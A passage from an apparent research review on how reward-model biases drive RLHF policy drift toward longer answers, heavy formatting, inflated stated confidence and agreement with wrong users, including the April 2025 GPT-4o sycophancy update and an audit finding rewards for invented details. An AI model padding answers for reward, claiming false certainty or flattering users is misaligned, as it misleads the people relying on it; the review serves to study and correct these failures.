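|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with length as the reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
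| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, gaps of one or two points are within sampling error. A formula that does not use the question did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, and no humans rated these outputs. But this bias can't explain the WebGPT results. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. On Stack, every method produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of comparisons, so length bias remains a good explanation there.

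So training on length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible, because repetitive padding is improbable under the reference policy and adding description lengthens an answer with the smallest penalty. The runs without a penalty fit this idea, since on WebGPT and RLCD they produced longer answers that the judges liked less.

Longer answers can also be better. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a magnet will separate. The reference policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then spent several sentences explaining why a magnet wouldn't sort glass, cups, or sand and salt. The new answer contains both a correction and padding, and measuring its length doesn't distinguish between them.

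### Changing PPO or changing the reward model

If length is just an easy route to reward, blocking it should push PPO toward other improvements. Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- tripling the KL coefficient;
- rescaling rewards by their running average and spread;
- subtracting a penalty for length;
- replacing overlong outputs in each batch with other samples.

Every run that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the reference policy and ended with less reward than standard PPO. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and replacing long outputs worked only on WebGPT. In the other cases, the reward did not rise.

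The most informative run is rescaling on WebGPT, which cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. Judges still preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 49% of the time, so the extra hundred or so tokens had not visibly improved the answers.

Changes to the reward model had more varied effects. "Balanced" data has equal numbers of pairs won by the shorter and the longer answer at each difference in length. "Augmented" data adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats a good answer to some other prompt. "Truncated" data drops about half the pairs, based on how confidently an earlier reward model scored them. Each cell below gives the correlation between length and reward, then the average length after PPO.

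| Reward model | WebGPT (100 tokens before PPO) | RLCD (59 before) | Stack (203 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens |
| Balanced | −0.13, no PPO result | 0.62, 82 | −0.09, 148 |
| Augmented | 0.35, 139 | 0.43, 112 | 0.37, 256 |
| Truncated | 0.67, 141 | 0.57, 97 | 0.31, 244 |

The study's best result came from the balanced reward model on Stack. The policy trained with it wrote 148 tokens on average, 55 fewer than before training, and judges preferred its answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. This win is more convincing than the others because the winning answers were shorter, so any bias the judges had toward length would have worked against them.

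Balancing did not work on every dataset, though. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the better answer only 52.6% of the time after balancing, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed. Newer methods also leave some correlation. A debiased reward model in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) had the lowest correlation of those compared on a static benchmark, but it was still 0.468.

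The table also allows a small test, which Singhal and colleagues did not set out to make, of whether the correlation predicts the drift in length. Its sign matched the direction of the drift in all eleven PPO runs, but its strength predicted the size of the drift poorly. On WebGPT, reward models with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 led to answers of nearly equal length, and on RLCD, training against the reward model with the weakest correlation produced the longest answers.

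One reason may be that a correlation ignores the spread of the scores, which affects how strongly PPO optimizes. The token limit also hides differences on Stack, and with only one run per cell, chance could easily affect the results.

### When the training algorithm lengthens answers

Longer answers may also come from the training loss rather than the reward model's preferences. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that language models write longer solutions as they learn mathematics partly because of GRPO's loss, which is averaged over each response's tokens and therefore divided by the response's length.

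Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage (reward relative to the group) of −1. Dividing by length gives each token of a 100-token answer a push of −0.01, but each token of a 400-token answer only −0.0025. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours the short ones.

In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

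Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, on a small Qwen model that earned a reward of one for each correct maths answer and zero otherwise. Answers got longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's answers kept getting longer. Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison changes two things at once.

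This matters for the 2023 results because Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, including TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used.

PPO itself probably wasn't the main cause of the longer answers in those experiments. On Stack, PPO shortened answers when the reward model was trained on balanced data, and a reward model for harmlessness, whose correlation with length was about −0.3, produced no lengthening. Answers did grow under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. They reached 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. The DPO result is weaker evidence, because *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found a length bias in policies trained with DPO but not in those trained with two methods that use reward scores directly.

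How much the division matters in general is unsettled. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO encourages longer outputs only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones, which is the within-prompt covariance condition again. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the division introduces only a minor bias in GRPO, where correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each update. The bias is larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that caps updates for whole responses instead of individual tokens.

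An experiment could separate the effects of the reward and the loss with four runs, using an ordinary reward and a length-neutral one, each with and without the division by length. Growth in answer length under the neutral reward would show the effect of the loss by itself, and any extra growth under the ordinary reward with the same loss would show what the reward adds. Liu and colleagues varied the loss but not the reward.

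Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the opposite comparison in *Unlocking the Critic*. They took a network that had learned to predict whether a maths solution would be correct, froze it, and used its score as the reward. The score was biased against length. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. They then trained policies with four strengths of length correction, keeping the other PPO settings the same.

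With no correction, solutions became 35% shorter. With three increasing levels of correction, their length changed by −4%, +13% and +34%. When the reward came from a program that checks answers, length stayed flat. The loss by itself therefore caused little drift in length, and changing the reward was enough to make solutions grow longer instead of shorter. These are only four runs with a maths critic, but they are close to the experiment one would want for a preference reward model.

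### Length drift with newer reward models

Developers have worked hard on length bias since the crude reward models of 2023, but policies can still learn to give much longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO for 400 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open reward model. On a benchmark of hard chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for Qwen3-8B and from 1,139 to 2,374 for Qwen3-4B.

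The doubling in length is odd because Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models, if anything, slightly overcorrect against long responses. A policy's answers can still double in length under such a reward model if the longer answers also contain more of what it scores highly. The loss is a less obvious possible cause. The GRPO objective stated for these runs doesn't divide by length, but the runs used veRL, whose PPO code did divide by length when Liu and colleagues examined it.

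Did the policies need the extra tokens? In the same length-inflation paper, Li and colleagues trained a second set of policies after multiplying each reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ was 0.00133 for chat. On the same hard prompts, the results were:

| Policy | Score and length before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with rescaled rewards |
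|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |

The rescaled 8B run also matched ordinary GRPO's reward during training, so the policy could reach the same reward at roughly its original length. In 2023, by contrast, every attempt to restrain length in PPO lowered reward. A share calculated from length buckets describes how a policy gained its reward, but the policy may have been able to reach the same score another way.

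With this $\alpha$, an answer twice as long as its group's average loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to one of average length. If such a small penalty is enough to keep answers from doubling in length, the advantage of extra length was probably small too, at least late in training. GRPO can still turn tiny differences in reward into full-sized updates because it divides them by the group's standard deviation.

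These scores come from judges with no correction for length. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that does correct for it, ordinary GRPO raised the 8B policy's win rate from 50.2% to 53.5% but lowered the 4B policy's from 40.1% to 33.9%. With rescaling, both improved, the 8B policy to 55.8% and the 4B policy to 44.1%. The extra length made at least the smaller policy's answers worse. Shortening answers can have side effects, though. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to GRPO training, the policy's answers became more confident.

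In other cases, a reward model favours length but the policy's answers don't get longer. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to change the length of answers while keeping their content. In 47% of 49,861 pairs, selected because the preferred answer was longer, most of the rewrites reversed a reward model's choice. This is better evidence than any correlation that length causes higher scores, although filler and redundancy may affect scores for reasons other than length.

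Kim and colleagues then ran PPO against a baseline reward model that clearly gave higher scores to longer answers on a static benchmark. Average length went from 2,061 to 2,048 (probably characters), and the length-controlled win rate rose only from 17% to 19%, so the policy may hardly have changed. With reward models retrained on the rewritten pairs, PPO roughly halved the length, to between 1,072 and 1,118, and raised the win rate to 36–37%.

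Responses can also become much longer when a developer changes how a reward model values other features. Wang and colleagues edited the value that a reward model placed on headers, lists, summaries and links. Under two of the eight edited models, responses grew so long that 48% and 30% of them hit the token limit.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports the same difficulty in a production system, a large reasoning model. The model's developers diversified the reward model's training data, added adversarial examples and changed its architecture, but reward models that passed offline checks often still showed length bias during reinforcement learning. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to gain reward by writing longer answers without solving more problems.

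## Do formatting, confidence and agreement follow the reward model too?

Experiments on formatting, stated confidence and agreement with the user have mostly found drift in the direction the reward model favours. However, the size of the preference has not reliably predicted the size of the drift, and one clear preference produced almost none. Every answer has a length for the reward model to score, but other features can be absent. A policy may hardly ever use bold type, for example, or never state how sure it is unless someone asks.

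### Formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured the preference for bold type by removing the bold from responses, leaving the words unchanged, and counting how often a reward model scored the original higher. A reward model with no preference for bold type should score the original higher about 50% of the time.

They did the same for lists, emojis, links and other patterns, with 200 pairs for each, and the results varied a lot between models. FsfairX, an open reward model, chose the version with bold type in 95.5% of pairs, the one with a list in 68.5%, and the one with emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM, another open model, chose bold type in 98% of pairs and lists in 50.5%, which is close to chance.

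These win rates don't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that always added a hundredth of a point for bold type would score 100% on this test, but a bonus that small would rarely decide which of two real answers scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately introduced format preferences. They started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings from GPT-4, and removed every response pair that contained the formats in question. They used the remaining pairs as a baseline and added a few in which the two responses differed only in format and the formatted one was preferred.

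| Pairs added to the baseline data | Chose bold type | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% bold | 61.0% | not tested |
| 0.35% bold | 66.0% | not tested |
| 0.70% bold | 88.0% | not tested |
| 0.14% list | not tested | 71.5% |
| 0.35% list | not tested | 74.0% |
| 0.70% list | not tested | 77.5% |
| 1.40% list | not tested | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list | 83.0% | 80.0% |

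A dose of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, each figure could be off by up to about seven points, so the baseline had no measurable preference for lists. The planted preferences are no stronger than those that arise naturally. A reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback data chose bold type 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

Next they used four reward models to select answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by best-of-$n$ sampling: the baseline, one biased toward bold type, one toward lists, and one toward both. Under the model biased toward both, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the other three models, though typically by less under the baseline.

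Nine points is a small increase for a reward model that scored the bold version higher in 83% of the edited pairs. If bold type alone had decided the scores, and every prompt had started at 42.8%, best-of-4 would already have reached 89%. Either other differences between answers affected the score far more, or the answers to many prompts all used bold type or all lacked it, so selecting among them could not change how often it appeared.

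The baseline's effect on lists is harder to explain. Removing a list made no measurable difference to which version this reward model chose, yet selecting responses by its scores made lists more common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the training data doesn't fully remove the bias. That is plausible for bold type, which the baseline still chose 57.5% of the time. For lists, it is at least as plausible that the reward model favored another quality that often accompanies them, such as thoroughness. It could also give a few lists large bonuses and many others small penalties, which the win rate wouldn't show.

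Offline DPO had a similar effect. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues drew five answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs. With all four reward models, the policy used more bold type and more lists than before. Planting a bias toward bold type increased its use further, and planting biases toward both formats increased the use of both.

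### Online training and rare formats

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already formats heavily, so for online training Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which formats less, and used only the doubly biased reward model. For online DPO, they split 60,000 prompts into three rounds and drew fresh answers from the latest policy before each round, whereas for offline DPO they drew all the answers from the starting model. The last two rows below are public models that other developers trained from the same starting model.

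| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Public online DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Public PPO model | 7.9% | 57.4% |

One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did on all 60,000, and later rounds could build on this. The starting model used bold type in about 0.4% of answers, so the reward model had few bolded answers to favour at first. If the first round raised that rate to offline DPO's 4.2%, the reward model would have had about eleven times as many in the second.

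Under online DPO, bold type and lists rose by almost the same amount, 27 and 29 percentage points, and the reward model's win rates for them were also close, at 83% and 80%. This match between preference and drift is mostly luck. The factor $p(1-p)$, which scales drift under weak optimization, was 53 times larger for lists than for bold type at the start, so with equal reward gaps, lists should have moved much further at first.

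Online DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by 99 and the odds of lists by only 3.4. If every prompt behaved alike, an exponential tilt would need a reward gap nearly four times as large for bold type as for lists to produce these changes. This fits Zhang and colleagues' remark that the bias toward bold type tends to dominate when they plant both biases in equal proportions. The win rates don't show this difference because they count narrow and wide wins the same.

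The online runs also lack a control, since no policy was trained online against the baseline reward model. This matters because the developers of the two public models used other reward models, without the planted pairs, and one model still used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than either policy trained online against the deliberately biased reward model.

### Confidence

A model can express confidence through a number or through its wording, and both affect reward models' scores. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared the same response with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). Every reward model they tested favoured the high score to some degree, whether the response was good or bad. The preference was weaker when the prompt hadn't asked for a confidence score.

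Fein and colleagues tested confidence expressed in words instead of numbers, comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with the same answers stated plainly. A correct answer is more useful without a hedge, so a preference for plain statements is not always a bias. By their standard, a reward model that can answer the question should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

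Their five reward models mostly failed to reward hedging even when the answer was wrong. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose a hedged correct answer over a plain wrong one 26.5% of the time.

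Results also varied by subject. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer in 5.6% of cases on the maths questions, but in 62.6% on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with believable wrong answers. An average over subjects could therefore mislead a developer whose training prompts cover only one of them.

Fein and colleagues trained no policies in that study, but Leng and colleagues ran PPO on two, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using the same 20,480 underlying prompts each time. Three of their versions separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the reward model:

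- **Plain PPO** used an ordinary reward model, and no prompt asked for a confidence score.
- **PPO with confidence requests** kept that reward model but asked for a score from 0 to 10 in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.
- **PPO with a calibrated reward model** used the same requests. Leng and colleagues had first fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on the better response of each training pair and low confidence on the worse one.

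Their main measure is expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\big|$$

Here $n_k$ of the $n$ answers fall in group $k$. This error rises when confidence drifts up, but it also falls when accuracy improves, so it doesn't measure drift directly. The error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error. It equals that sum if the policy is overconfident in every group.

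The table averages over six question sets, for answers without written-out reasoning.

| Policy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B before PPO | 51% | 0.43 | 9.4 |
| Plain PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 9.5 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 54% | 0.46 | 10.0 |
| PPO with a calibrated reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B before PPO | 55% | 0.40 | 9.5 |
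| Plain PPO | 56% | 0.40 | 9.6 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 55% | 0.41 | 9.7 |
| PPO with a calibrated reward model | 56% | 0.33 | 8.8 |

Trained with an ordinary reward model on prompts that asked for its confidence, the Llama policy learned to claim near-total certainty. On grade-school maths, its accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error was 89.5%. These add up to 100%, as they would if it answered "Confidence: 10" every time. Its stated confidence on that set was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

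Mistral drifted less. Leng and colleagues trained it with a learning rate one fifth as high and a starting KL coefficient five times as large, so optimization was weaker.

Replacing the reward model with a calibrated version reversed the result, giving a lower calibration error on all six question sets for both policies. Much of this gain came from lower confidence overall. On the Llama policy, the average chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 51% to 56%, roughly its level before PPO.

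### A preference without much drift

Plain PPO used the same ordinary reward model, which preferred high confidence scores, but it barely changed the policy's stated confidence. Leng and colleagues say that plain PPO makes calibration worse, but for the Llama policy's short answers, calibration error fell on four of the six question sets, partly because accuracy improved.

This is likely because the policy had no occasion to write confidence scores during training, so PPO had nothing to reinforce. When some of the prompts included a request for a score, confidence moved toward the maximum. Lamparth and colleagues also found no drift in confidence in their GRPO runs without a length penalty.

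Ordinary training can still raise stated confidence. Leng and colleagues compared public models before and after RLHF, including a PPO model trained from the same Llama checkpoint. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave varied confidence scores before RLHF and mostly high ones after it. The plain PPO run may have been too short to have this effect, or the public model's training prompts may have led it to state its confidence more often. Testing the reward model alone can't show which prompts will trigger its preference.

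### Agreement

Reward models often favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of cases. When the user suggested the right answer instead, agreement ranged from 60% to nearly 100%.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward agreement by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, a method that had worked well for hedging. The method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Agreement is part of an answer's content, unlike bold type, which a developer can delete without changing what the answer says.

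Shapira and colleagues tested whether a preference for agreement predicts drift, using three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They left the reward models unchanged and used prompts in which the user pressured the assistant. The questions came from general-knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer by asking whether it was sure.

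For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. The accuracy-first answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the supportive answers did on roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and about the same for all three reward models.

Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average reward. They ran best-of-$n$ sampling on a separate policy, a Llama 3 model that had not been through RLHF. As $n$ increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where supportive answers had scored higher, and less common on the others. Each group as a whole shifted in the direction the reward gap predicted, but Shapira and colleagues don't report how many individual prompts did.

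This was not a very demanding test, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. If it scores supportive answers higher, selecting the highest-scoring answers will tend to favour supportive ones. The gap might not have transferred from answers written under instruction to another model's ordinary answers, but it did. That is useful because measuring it directly would take a great many samples from a policy that seldom agrees with false beliefs. The balanced sets don't show how often the policy agrees without instruction, though, so they can't predict the size of the drift.

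Shapira and colleagues also point out that the two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Supportive answers might be warmer, longer or less hedged, and the study didn't control for length or sentiment. Fein and colleagues' reward models penalised hedging heavily, so some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for confidence.

The evidence from training is weaker. Shapira and colleagues found more agreement in a public PPO version of their Llama model than in the model it came from. They present this as matching the best-of-n result, but they had found a reward gap in favour of agreement on only a minority of prompts. Agreement could still increase overall if the gaps were larger on those prompts, or if the policy's answers varied more there. The public model's developers may also have used a different reward model, in which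 case the measured gaps would be weak evidence about its training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar change reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

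A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces part of OpenAI's first explanation. The company said that it teaches its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the GPT-4o update had focused too much on short-term feedback. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The episode shows that sycophancy can increase in a widely used product, and that the developer blamed the feedback it had trained on. It doesn't show that a reward model's preference for agreement caused the change. Testing that would require measuring how the reward model scored answers that agreed with users and answers that corrected them, and training a second version with less weight on short-term feedback. The repairs planned in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* don't isolate the cause either, because they change both the training techniques and the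 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

### Which comparisons support a causal claim?

To show that a preference causes drift, an experimenter has to change the preference and keep the rest of the training the same. Only the first two comparisons below do this.

| Comparison | What differed | Does it show that the preference caused drift? |
|---|---|---|
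| Zhang and colleagues, best-of-n and offline DPO | Planted pairs in the reward model's training data | Yes, for the drift beyond the baseline's |
| Leng and colleagues, PPO with confidence requests | Ordinary or calibrated reward model | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, online DPO and PPO | Training method, with one biased reward model throughout | No |
| Leng and colleagues, public models | Before or after RLHF | No |
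| Shapira and colleagues, best-of-n | Number of samples, on two groups of prompts | In part |
| GPT-4o update | Model version | No |

The planted format pairs are the cleanest intervention because the two responses in each pair differ only in format. But both formats also became more common under the baseline reward model, so the planted pairs explain only the additional drift. The experiment doesn't show why the baseline increase occurred.

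Leng and colleagues altered an existing preference instead of adding a new one. Their extra fine-tuning could also have changed the reward model in other ways, such as the spread of its scores, but a different spread would only have sped up or slowed the rise in confidence. With the calibrated reward model, the ceiling on average confidence ended below its starting level for both policies, so the changed preference is the better explanation.

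Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n experiment falls in between. Selection by reward caused the change in agreement, because nothing else differed between small and large $n$. But it is unclear whether the reward model was scoring agreement or a style that came with it. A stronger test would train two reward models on the same data, except that one would also see pairs in which an agreeing answer is preferred to a correction of the same length and tone. It would then train a policy against each reward model.

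## Why do some biases show only on the policy's own outputs?

A reward model's measured preferences depend on the responses used to test it. Developers usually test reward models on static pairs of responses, which can fail to reveal a preference that later changes what the policy writes.

### Linear reliance

Lamparth and colleagues make this dependence precise with a quantity they call linear reliance. Take a list of features, such as length, number of bullets and stated confidence, and give each one a weight. The linear reliance is the set of weights whose weighted sum comes closest to the reward, by least squares, over some chosen set of responses:

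$$g(r;\mu) = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Phi\, r]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the column of feature values for a response, and $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts and responses. The first factor corrects for overlap between features. For example, if long answers tend to have more bullets, it keeps length from getting credit for the reward associated with bullets.

This version changes when someone adds a constant to every score for one prompt, although the optimized policy doesn't. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a centred version, which first subtracts each prompt's averages from the features and the reward. With a single feature it reduces to

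$$g_{\text{cent}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(f)]}$$

which is the within-prompt covariance divided by the feature's within-prompt variance. For length, the result is in points per word.

In the invented exercise example, the policy writes 10-word and 40-word answers equally often, and only the 40-word answers include the advice that earns a point. Dividing the covariance of 7.5 by the variance of length, 225, gives a reliance on length of +0.033 points per word. Now suppose a static set also has equal numbers of 10-word and 40-word answers to the same question, but 40% of the short answers include the advice and only 20% of the long ones do. On that set, the same reward model's reliance on length is −0.007 points per word.

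A developer who trusted the static set would conclude that the reward model slightly penalizes length. Adding 0.007 points per word would bring the length reliance measured on the static set to zero, but it would raise the reliance measured on the policy's own samples from 0.033 to 0.040.

Adding advice as a second feature solves the problem on the static set, where length gets a weight of 0 and advice a weight of 1. It doesn't help on the policy's samples, because length and advice always occur together there, so no regression can separate their effects.

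If the reward were exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, the weights would be the same on every set of responses in which those features vary separately. The weights change when the list omits something the reward model responds to, or when the relationship between a feature and the reward is curved. For example, if a reward model's scores rise up to 300 words and fall after that, the weight on length is positive among short answers and negative among long ones. Nobody can list everything a large neural network responds to, so the weights will normally change somewhat between datasets.

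### Features missing from the static set

A static set gives no information about a feature that never occurs in it, and the formula for linear reliance would divide by zero. Rare features are nearly as hard to test. If a feature appears in two pairs out of a thousand, a preference for it can change the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Optimization can make a rare feature common, though. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, online DPO raised the share of answers with bold type from 0.4% to 27%.

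Some preferences are so odd that ordinary preference data would be unlikely to reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues describe a separate 2026 audit by Wang and others of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The auditors rewrote answers to add a candidate feature without changing the length, then compared the reward model's scores with the verdicts of a strong language model acting as judge. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 features that the judge disliked, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official.

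The auditors caution that a policy may not learn everything its reward model rewards. Triple spaces will probably stay harmless because language models rarely write them, so training has little to reinforce. Invented details are more worrying because language models produce them even without being rewarded for it.

### When a feature accompanies quality in only one set

Length can accompany better answers in one set and worse answers in another. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the preferred answer was longer more often than not. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built their pairs differently. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from one language model, checked them automatically, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one.

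Their comparison includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just favours the longer answer. It picked the correct answer in 52% of instruction-following pairs, 50% of maths pairs and 31% of coding pairs. A reward model that scored only correctness would therefore appear to penalise length on the coding tasks.

Several real reward models did badly on the same coding pairs, and two of the better-known ones picked the correct answer less than half the time. When Frick and colleagues used reward models to select among coding samples, many of the models showed over-optimization, meaning that the selected answers got worse as the number of samples rose. A reward model that looks sound on mixed chat data can therefore favour wrong answers among the samples a policy draws.

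A feature can also become more common even though the reward model penalizes it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that reward models scored answers containing a certain word lower than answers without it on matched pairs, but higher among policy samples, where the word tended to appear in better answers.

In such cases, an edit correctly measures what the word itself does to the score but gives the wrong direction for the drift.

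### Differences between prompts

Researchers often measure length bias by pooling answers to many prompts and correlating length with reward. The result mixes two relationships that can have opposite signs. An invented example with two prompts and four answers shows how:

| Prompt | Length in words | Score | Score after removing the pooled trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| A | 120 | 0.8 | −0.38 |
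| B | 300 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| B | 320 | 2.8 | −0.34 |

Within each prompt, the shorter answer scores 0.2 points higher, even though the correlation of +0.98 between length and score across all four answers suggests an extreme bias toward longer ones. Optimization can change how the policy answers each prompt but not which prompt it is given, so it will make the answers shorter.

The pooled covariance is the sum of a part within prompts and a part between them:

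$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,r) = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(f,r \mid x)] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)$$

In the example, 99 is the sum of −1 and 100. The 100 dominates the sum, but only the −1 affects what the policy learns.

The between-prompt part of the correlation isn't well defined, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's reward offset arbitrary. Subtracting 4 points from the rewards of both answers to prompt B would change the pooled correlation from +0.98 to −1 without changing the reward model's predicted preferences or the optimized policy.

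Correcting the apparent bias does harm here. Subtracting the pooled trend of 0.0098 points per word brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, as the last column of the table shows, but it also doubles the shorter answer's advantage from 0.2 points to 0.4. If the policy starts by writing both answers equally often, then at the KL optimum for $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the short answer 88% of the time with the original scores and 98% with the corrected ones.

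This problem affects pooled correlations and any debiasing method that relies on them. It doesn't affect accuracy on preference pairs, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

### Two debiasing methods under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this happens with real reward models by re-examining two published methods for removing length bias.

The first comes from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. It needs no retraining. One scores a large batch of answers to many prompts, fits a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtracts the curve's value from each score:

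$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r\big(\ell(y)\big)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the answer and $\hat r$ is the fitted curve. The method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length, so that any trend in the curve must be bias. A flexible curve would cope with the two-prompt example, where the lengths for A and B don't overlap. In a real batch, answers of the same length come from many different prompts, and the curve mixes the two relationships again.

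Huang and colleagues report that in their original tests, the method raised the accuracy of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. They also used the corrected scores to label data for DPO, and length-controlled win rates improved for all four combinations of language model and reward model.

The second method deletes a direction from the reward model's internal activity. Fein and colleagues also tried it on hedging and agreement. To find the direction for length, they collected long and short answers to the same questions, averaged the network's internal state for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Because the questions are the same for both groups, differences between prompts largely cancel.

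For the new test, Lamparth and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. The prompts were open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The team fitted each correction on some of the prompts, then used five reward models to select the best of the 64 answers to each remaining prompt (512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K).

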